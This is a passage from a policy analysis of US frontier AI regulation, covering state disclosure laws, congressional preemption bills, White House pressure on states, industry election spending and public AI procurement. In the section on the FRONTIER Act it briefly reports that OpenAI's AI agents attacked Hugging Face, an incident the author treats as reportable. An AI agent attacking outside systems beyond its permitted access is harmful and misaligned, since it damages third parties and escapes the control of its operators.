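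The president could also conceivably displace state disclosure rules without a vote in Congress, by making an international agreement on frontier AI. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because the law interfered with agreements that President Clinton had made with European governments. The Court has since read that decision narrowly.

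### Whether anyone has sued over the frontier laws

xAI's three suits and the Justice Department's two filings all concern other laws. A minor challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 could have gone unnoticed, but a suit by a leading developer or the Justice Department would be the most important case in the field and very hard to miss. Almost certainly there isn't one.

To challenge state AI safety laws in court, the Justice Department would have to rely on weak arguments about interstate commerce or preemption, because the First Amendment claim belongs to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and would look foolish attacking it. xAI is the obvious exception, since it trains frontier models and is willing to sue states. The administration would also lack some of its usual allies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market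 think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

Timing now also works against a challenger. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Frank thought three months was too long to wait before asking for an emergency order in Minnesota. By early December, five months had passed since Illinois enacted its law, and more than eight since New York enacted its amended act. Another judge might be more forgiving, but a company that wants either law blocked before New Year has already waited a long time. It could still sue afterwards and ask for a final ruling, but that takes longer, and the law would stay in force in the meantime.

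### The appeal that would settle most

The most informative ruling would be a Ninth Circuit decision on the merits of xAI's appeal over training data. It would address how far California can go in requiring an AI developer to publish information about its own models, and it would bind every federal trial judge in the state.

If the court treats the summaries as factual disclosure under *Zauderer*, SB 53 becomes considerably safer, though not completely safe, because a safety framework contains more opinion than a list of data sources. If the court follows *X Corp.* instead, a developer could use the new precedent to challenge SB 53's published frameworks. The law would then be in serious trouble, since a duty to list data sources is easier to defend than a duty to publish a safety framework.

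The judges could also avoid the question, for instance by holding that xAI hadn't shown enough harm, and the ruling would then settle very little. New York and Illinois fall under different appeals courts, so a loss for California would not suspend their laws, but it would encourage lawsuits there. If those courts disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, the Supreme Court would probably have to decide.

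## Whether Congress will override state laws

Congress could displace all three frontier laws with one statute, which no lawsuit or grant condition can do. Congressional Republicans have been trying to limit state AI rules since May 2025. Their proposals have gradually come to cover fewer state laws and offer stricter federal duties in return, but none has passed.

### Three attempts without a federal safety rule

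In May 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) notes that this would have blocked even state laws that didn't conflict with federal ones. No federal rule would have replaced them. The sponsors chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need.

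The moratorium failed because Republicans disagreed about it. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

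In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. This time they needed Democratic votes in the Senate and still had no federal safety rules to offer in exchange. They gave up in early December, and days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. During the attempt, the research institute LawAI predicted that any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal AI policy.

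The White House then released a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Just Security, a law and policy journal, expects the White House to target state laws that make frontier developers report on safety or that could make them liable for catastrophic harm. General laws such as negligence would remain in force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the framework. It had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The framework was a set of recommendations, and Congress has not enacted it. Within weeks of its release, Anthropic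 announced Mythos, and it became harder to win support for a light national standard.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed and wrote that Mythos's cyber abilities had persuaded her. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act.

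For three years, states could not establish, continue or enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to report every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue alongside the federal government, an arrangement the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called cooperative federalism.

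The two sponsors made large concessions to each other, but the draft pleased few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

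Bullock objected to the word "development", which the draft defined to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Courts tend to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be void if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override California's training-data law and parts of a Texas law against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. He worried more that it would block the stricter laws states would otherwise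 pass between 2027 and 2029.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that Congress could displace state laws before the federal audits existed, since nobody had yet developed the testing methods or certified the assessors. If that work took two years, the audits would be in place for only the last third of the freeze.

### The FRONTIER Act

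Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's sections on frontier safety but drops those on jobs and education. It also drops the whistleblower protection, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called the draft's "best-thought-out provision".

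The bill sorts developers by what they earned and what they spent on AI over the previous 36 months.

- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the period. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit.
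- A *very large frontier developer* has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

These thresholds are quite different from the states'. A start-up that has raised billions but sells little would be "large" under the bill but escape the heavier state duties. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in annual AI spending would face the heavier state duties but not be "large" under the bill, because its AI spending over three years comes to $900 million. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even as training gets cheaper.

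Most of the rest comes from the states. Bullock found parts of the June draft "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, and the July bill took more from Illinois, including SB 315's wording on auditors' competence and on the developer's right to restrict auditors' note-taking.

| Provision | Where it comes from | What the FRONTIER Act changes |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | All three state laws | Adds help with cyber weapons |
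| Safety framework | SB 53 | Must meet minimum requirements that the Commerce Department sets |
| Definition of a critical safety incident | SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
| 72 hours to report an incident | RAISE Act and SB 315 | Reports go to Commerce, and to states that opt in |
| Yearly compliance audit | SB 315 | Covers only the framework, not the transparency reports |
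| Registration | RAISE Act and SB 315 | Fine of $10,000 a day instead of $1,000 |
| Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | No state law | New |

The change to the incident definition may be the most useful. Under the bill, a developer would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had died. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which none of the state definitions covered. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

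Licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is vague enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't require it to adopt them. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

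The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Penalties for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No one, including the president, could use any other federal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration would therefore have trouble repeating its June export order against Anthropic on that ground.

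### What section 9 would do to the states

Section 9 bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date.

It is unclear whether "new" covers duties that states have already enacted, and it is odd that the sponsors left the section's most important question to the courts. If "new" means "passed after this Act", SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive, and only later additions would be preempted. If it means "on top of the federal duties", all three laws would lose most of their content. A state would point out that the June draft expressly barred states from *continuing* laws in effect and that the July bill left that phrase out. A developer would cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section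 Summary*, which describes the clause as "aimed at" the three state laws. Courts give a statute's text much more weight than a sponsor's summary, but since 2016 the Supreme Court has refused to presume in the states' favor when a statute has an express preemption clause. The states have the better argument on the wording, though probably only slightly.

If the developers' reading won, there would be gaps in oversight. Section 9 has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months, a developer might not have to report serious incidents to any state or federal office. Verifiers would start work a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same complaint about the verifiers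 in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and expects the market for them to take years to develop.

The section exempts four kinds of state law: general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules on how businesses and other users deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The first exemption would protect California's nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI. The last would let a state set contract requirements that it could no longer impose by statute. The text refers to purchasing by "State governments", so it is less clear whether cities could do the same. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three subjects.

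The express clause, at least as worded, would also spare a much stricter kind of law. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act, requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so it would fall outside the clause even though the milder duties that states have passed would be forbidden. A court might still find the ban preempted by implication, on the ground that Congress had left decisions about stopping a model to the Commerce Secretary.

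### The November revision and the Illinois audit

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes section 9 to what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not been published as of 29 November, so it isn't known who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

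If the bill doesn't say who decides whether a state law can stand, judges will decide when a developer or the Justice Department sues. The state could enforce its law in the meantime unless a court suspended it. If the bill gives the decision to the Commerce Department, states would depend on the department that Trump ordered to list "onerous" state laws. Supporters of federal floors often cite the Clean Air Act, as the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress (2025) does. Under that act, states can set stricter limits for factories without federal permission, but California needs a waiver from the federal environmental agency to set its own standards for new cars. A hostile administration can therefore get in the way.

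Whether Illinois's yearly audit survives would depend on these details. Under a ceiling like the July text, a developer would argue that the audit is a new obligation on a forbidden subject. If the court took "new" to mean later than the federal act, Illinois would win, because it enacted the audit in 2026. If the court took "new" to mean additional, Illinois could still argue that a duty identical to a federal one adds nothing, an argument similar to one the Supreme Court accepted about medical devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). That might save the check on whether a developer follows its own framework. But the check on transparency reports and public statements goes beyond the federal audit, so under this reading it would be preempted. The company with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in three-year AI spending would owe no federal audit, so Illinois's entire audit would be additional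 for that company and it would go unaudited.

Under a floor, Illinois would almost certainly keep the audit for that company, because some audit protects the public more than none. For OpenAI or Google, the result would depend on whether the judge compared the laws as a whole or requirement by requirement. The federal scheme is stricter overall, with its licensed verifiers and emergency orders, so a judge comparing whole laws could find that it displaced Illinois's. Comparing individual requirements would preserve the Illinois checks that have no federal equivalent. Trahan could settle this by adding a sentence that tells courts to compare individual requirements, which would help the states more than the word "floor" would.

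### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A federal floor suits a Democratic majority, but it removes most of what Republicans and the industry wanted from the deal, because companies would get federal duties and still have to follow stricter state ones. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill, and it has less reason to support the revision. Trump could veto a floor, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Republican minority could block a floor there.

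Rival plans include one from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, which would set federal safety protocols for large frontier developers, with reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and preempt state rules on managing catastrophic risk. House Democrats' commission on AI complained that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked in reply which bill did, and urged critics to help fix the draft or introduce a serious alternative.

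Congress will most likely pass no statute in 2027 or 2028, which would leave the state laws in force. That depends on Democrats staying united, and some have already accepted a federal ceiling on state rules, including Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, who sponsored the July text. Enough Democrats might accept a ceiling again if a serious AI incident made Congress urgently want emergency powers, or if leaders attached a deal to a must-pass spending bill.

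## Whether states weaken their own laws under pressure

States can weaken their own AI laws even if Congress does nothing. Since 2024, at least five states have narrowed, replaced or shelved AI rules without a court ruling or act of Congress requiring it. Democratic governors drove most of the cuts in California, New York and Colorado. In Utah and Louisiana, legislators dropped bills after the White House objected.

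### What California and New York took out

SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first frontier bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were. For a violation that caused harm, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the model's training cost. For the cheapest covered model, that was $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

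Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He thought it was too broad and feared it would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He also objected that it didn't cover small, specialised models. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't cover them either, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The difference was that SB 53 placed a lighter burden on developers. Pressure from the White House can't explain the veto, because Biden was still president and his reporting rules for large models were in force.

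Newsom's experts did not ask for all of the cuts. The working group he set up after the veto recommended third-party audits in its final report, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. City & State New York (2025), in an account sympathetic to the bill's New York counterpart, attributes SB 53's late changes to lobbying by AI developers.

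New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session, which lets the governor seek changes after it has passed. Governor Hochul took almost all the time she had to decide, and in December she offered to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. AI companies had been asking for that, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

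Legislators won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, the oversight office and the requirement for detail in frameworks, according to the IAPP. But the amendment removed the ban on risky releases and the duty to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, and it cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
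|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes |
| Take steps to keep the risk reasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Sources differ | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
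| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | 10% and 30% of training cost | $1 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

New York's legislators, not the governor, had removed the whistleblower section in an earlier amendment. They may also have removed the audit requirement. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists it among the provisions that the final amendment dropped, while MultiState describes it as part of the bill as first introduced.

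The cuts to New York's RAISE Act are better explained by California's SB 53 than by federal pressure. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, while Hochul and the legislators were still negotiating, and she signed the act eight days later, so the federal threat didn't stop New York from legislating. But once one large state had a law that developers could accept, they could ask every other state to match it, and the need to "avoid a patchwork" became an argument for removing provisions. The California effect usually describes a strict rule spreading, whereas Hochul used California's rule to weaken a stricter one.

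Illinois shows that later states can go further than California. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Perez, and restored the audit that California had given up. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's order, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" (ABC News). But Illinois did not restore the bar on risky releases, and neither of the other two states has enacted one.

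### Colorado replaced its law before anyone enforced it

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) is the best available example of a state undoing a major AI law it had already enacted, though the law was about discrimination rather than catastrophe. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required the companies behind them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

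Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). They tried and failed to revise it in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that summer, several competing bills died, and legislators agreed only to delay the law from February to June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, which published a draft in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted the draft almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect in January 2027.

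The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the yearly impact assessments. It also ends reporting to the attorney general, according to EPIC. It covers the same areas, from hiring to lending, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes new exemptions for some health care companies. Companies must still tell people when an automated system is used on them and explain decisions that go against them. People can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but companies first get 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

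Colorado was already working to narrow its AI law before Trump's executive order singled it out and before xAI sued. Governor Polis had wanted a narrower law since the day he signed the first one. He formed the working group two months before the order, and the group published its draft before xAI sued in April. Colorado passed the replacement within weeks of the lawsuit, before any judge had ruled. The lawsuit and the order may have helped the 2026 bill pass where earlier ones had failed, but the approaching June start date may have helped too, and their effects are hard to separate.

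Colorado's law and the frontier laws each lost a duty to prevent harm and kept a duty to disclose. A company can budget for publishing a document, but it cannot know in advance how much prevention a court will later decide was enough. If that is why companies fight one kind of duty and tolerate the other, the same cuts should appear in other states' bills, whatever the subject.

### How the White House stopped bills in Utah and Louisiana

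Utah's HB 286 would have been a fourth frontier law, and the first in a Republican state. The bill, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and to protect whistleblowers, with penalties capped at $1 million. A committee approved it unanimously, according to PYMNTS. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" without explaining why. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside and that it never got a final vote.

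Trump's order had promised to spare state laws on child safety, but that evidently gave little protection to Utah's HB 286, which was partly a child safety bill. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns, but couldn't explain what they were.

Louisiana legislators worried about losing federal broadband money. *Trump curbs state AI regs* (LaRose, 2026) reports that at least six legislators had dropped AI bills by the start of April, eliminating at least a third of the state's nearly 20. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on how insurers use AI. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills, one that would have protected musicians from AI imitations and one that would have made employers disclose automation. Cox said that rural parishes needed broadband and that he wouldn't do anything to hurt that (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana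 AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, 2026).

Louisiana's economic development agency told The Center Square (2026) that the order threatened only the state's non-deployment BEAD funds, not the money for building broadband networks. The $800 million usually quoted is the state's entire BEAD allocation. Legislators acted as though the construction money were also at risk, before the Commerce Department had published its rules.

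States would have good arguments in court against the BEAD condition, but those arguments didn't help Cox. Louisiana would have had to pass the bill, lose the money, sue and wait, to protect a law about musicians. A threat like this can work even if no judge would uphold it, and it works best on poorer states with more modest bills. Democrats are vulnerable too. In June 2025 a California Democrat pulled a bill requiring $15 internet plans because she feared losing the state's $1.86 billion in BEAD funding.

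Some Louisiana bills continued to advance. The state Senate voted 36 to 0 to ban the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, according to The Center Square. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House also lobbied against AI bills in at least four other Republican-controlled states: Florida, Nebraska, Missouri and Tennessee.

Many Republicans in state government resent this pressure. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump in March asking him to ease it, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors had asked Congress to drop its moratorium, and Republican attorneys general signed both letters that state attorneys general sent opposing preemption. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, thinks states should take the lead (KUER (2026)).

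So far this has done more to protect states' right to legislate than to produce laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a vocal opponent of preemption, couldn't get his own "AI bill of rights" through a Republican legislature in 2026. A governor risks little by opposing a federal ban but rather more by passing a frontier law that the president has personally called unwelcome, and no Republican-led state has passed one.

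### Money against the sponsors

The industry has also tried to defeat the sponsors of state AI laws in elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's largest donors include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

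Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Most of that came from the network around Public First, which favours stronger rules. Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million but stipulated that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

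Bores came second after the industry spent $8 million against him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI policies. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks began. This suggests the attacks may have helped Bores, though Calvin is an ally. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, so it is not clear that either side's money changed the result.

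Other sponsors did well. Wiener won his seat in Congress. Fiefia, who had spent months attacking the AI super PACs, beat a sitting senator in Utah's Republican primary with 69 percent of an early count reported by the Daily Herald. Anger over data centres also helped unseat Utah's Senate president that night, so concerns about their electricity and water use may have helped Fiefia as much as his support for frontier safety did.

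Meta and Google supplied most of the more than $20 million of AI money that had gone into state races by August, according to a campaign group critical of the industry that Jenkins cites. In California, technology companies and their allies supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups spending on legislative races, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*. The companies and their allies had already spent $39 million on influencing state politics in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). But Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for friendly candidates (Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing the New York Times), and Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

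The purpose of such spending may be to warn other politicians, as Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg. Legislators still seem willing to propose rules despite any such warning. States, including Republican-led ones, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director in ABC News. Yet by July they had enacted slightly fewer laws than a year earlier. The pressure appears to work later, when a bill reaches a governor or a majority leader who controls the calendar.

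### A stable minimum or a slow decline

The frontier laws look more like a stable minimum. Every enacted version requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and sets fines for violations. The most recent one adds an audit. No state has cut back a frontier law after it took effect. The laws may be stable because they require so little. Compliance costs developers perhaps 1 percent of revenue, which gives them little reason to demand repeal, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law.

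Only SB 53 has been in force for any length of time, though, and Colorado shows that a law can be undone before it starts. The state first postponed its law's start date, then replaced the law before the new date arrived. Illinois's audit duty begins only in 2028, so companies have the full 2027 legislative session to ask for more time. In California, Wiener is leaving Sacramento for Washington, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee to succeed Newsom. The governor mattered more than the legislature in all three Democratic states that cut their bills, so the change of governor in California could matter more than the money in legislative races.

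The clearest early sign of decline would be Illinois postponing its audit, even if the sponsors called the delay technical. Repealing incident reporting or the published frameworks would be worse, because companies already comply with those rules in California, and a state would be giving up something it had rather than something it had hoped for. If New York starts enforcing on 1 January 2027 as planned and Illinois keeps its 2028 date, states are probably holding to the minimum.

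Whether state standards rise depends on the fourth state to pass a frontier AI law. If that law includes an audit, legislators will have begun to copy Illinois instead of California, and developers will find it harder to present California's SB 53 as the natural limit. Fiefia has said he will keep working on AI in the Utah Senate. If Utah passed a version of HB 286 in 2027 despite another White House memo, that would be better evidence that states can resist federal pressure than anything a Democratic state could do, since Utah would be defying a president most of its voters supported. The more likely outcome over the next two years is that a few Democratic states pass disclosure laws and no Republican state does.

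## Whether cities, universities and state agencies can set rules as buyers

Cities have even less room than states to write AI safety rules. Two of the three states with frontier AI laws bar their cities from adding to them. But cities buy a lot of software, and they can question vendors and reject those whose answers they don't like. State agencies and public universities can do the same without a new statute.

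### What cities can no longer regulate

California's ban on local AI rules is narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides any local law adopted since 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and how they manage catastrophic risk. It would void a San Francisco ordinance that made OpenAI test whether its models help with nerve agents, but not one on hiring software or children's chatbots. Legislators added the ban late. An analysis by the California Legislature lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

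Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes regulating frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". The state constitution lets cities of more than 25,000 people govern themselves unless the legislature denies them a power, an arrangement called home rule. SB 315's bar on local rules isn't limited to catastrophic risk or to recent local laws, so Chicago probably couldn't even make a developer disclose how much electricity it used to train a frontier model.

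Illinois bars local regulation of frontier models only. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the bar as covering AI in general is too broad. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* supports the narrower reading, because it deleted a sentence that would have stopped home-rule cities from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial messages to consumers. New York's law does not address local rules, so New York City could try to write its own frontier rule, although a court might find that the state had left no room for one.

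Neither bar mentions purchasing. A department that turns down a contract isn't regulating the developer in the ordinary sense, so cities can probably still refuse contracts. An ordinance forbidding every city department to deal with a certain kind of developer would be riskier.

### From questionnaire to termination

A purchasing rule gives officials several chances to reject an AI system. In the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, an agency first decides whether to use AI for a task at all. It then questions the vendor about bias testing, security and training data, and uses the answers to write the contract. After the purchase, it must do the testing and monitoring it promised at the start.

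San José, a city of about a million people in Silicon Valley, has a similar process. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) requires an AI review for every new technology purchase. Under the *San Jose AI Policy*, the department overseeing a purchase must require vendors to disclose their use of AI and to supply technical documentation when the official in charge of the reviews wants it.

Answers to a questionnaire do little unless the contract makes them binding. The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, which contains the state's standard terms, for example, requires a contractor to tell the state in writing if it starts using generative AI that materially affects the system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. That includes AI from another company. If the contractor hides this use, the state can treat it as a breach and end the contract.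 The contractor is also liable for false output that damages the work it delivers.

Vendors can replace the model underlying a product after the contract is signed, so the product needs continued monitoring. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* has separate guidance on monitoring performance and on changes to the technology after the award. Some contracts require the vendor to carry insurance.

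### What buyers ask about safety

The best-known purchasing documents come from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started. Vendors had hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. By August 2025 the group had more than 850 member agencies, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

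The GovAI Coalition's main tool is a questionnaire for vendors, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The word "safety" does not appear in it. Four questions concern bias, and others cover training data, accuracy and data protection. The questions closest to safety are "What kinds of errors can it make (e.g., hallucinations)" and those on how the system handles outliers and whether a human can override its output. Nothing in the FactSheet covers dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights or loss of control. A developer could link to its safety framework in the last box, which invites vendors to share their "responsible AI strategy". The coalition also offers a template vendor agreement, which an early outline shows was planned to include human oversight, incident response, monitoring and auditing.

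Universities often assess vendors with a long security questionnaire called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). The 2025 version added questions on AI. Vendors must say whether they have assessed the risks of their AI, whether customers can switch the AI features off, and whether the features can be switched off quickly after an incident. The off switch protects the university from the product, but it does nothing about a model that a criminal is using elsewhere.

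The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), Governor Newsom's March order on state purchasing, gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their "policies and safeguards to protect public safety". It lists three subjects: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights. The list omits catastrophic risk but is expressly not exhaustive.

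| Document | Closest thing to a safety requirement | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Describe likely errors and what causes them | The agency may buy elsewhere |
| HECVAT | Explain whether AI features can be switched off after an incident | The university may buy elsewhere |
| California contract terms | AI must be "reasonably well-designed to avoid harmful, offensive, dangerous, and unlawful impact" | Remedies for breach of contract |
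| Order N-5-26 | Attest to safeguards against misuse | Depends on certifications the state has yet to adopt |

The word "dangerous" in California's contract terms is the strongest safety language in any of these documents. But the terms don't define what level of danger is unacceptable, and the duty covers only the AI in what the contractor delivers, so it wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company.

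City officials have good reasons to ask about other things, since wrong chatbot advice about building permits is a much more likely problem for them than a nerve agent. Still, they could easily add a question about which frontier model a product runs on and where the model's developer has published the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

### What vendors answer

In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues tested how well the FactSheet works. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, and two reviewers scored each one on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

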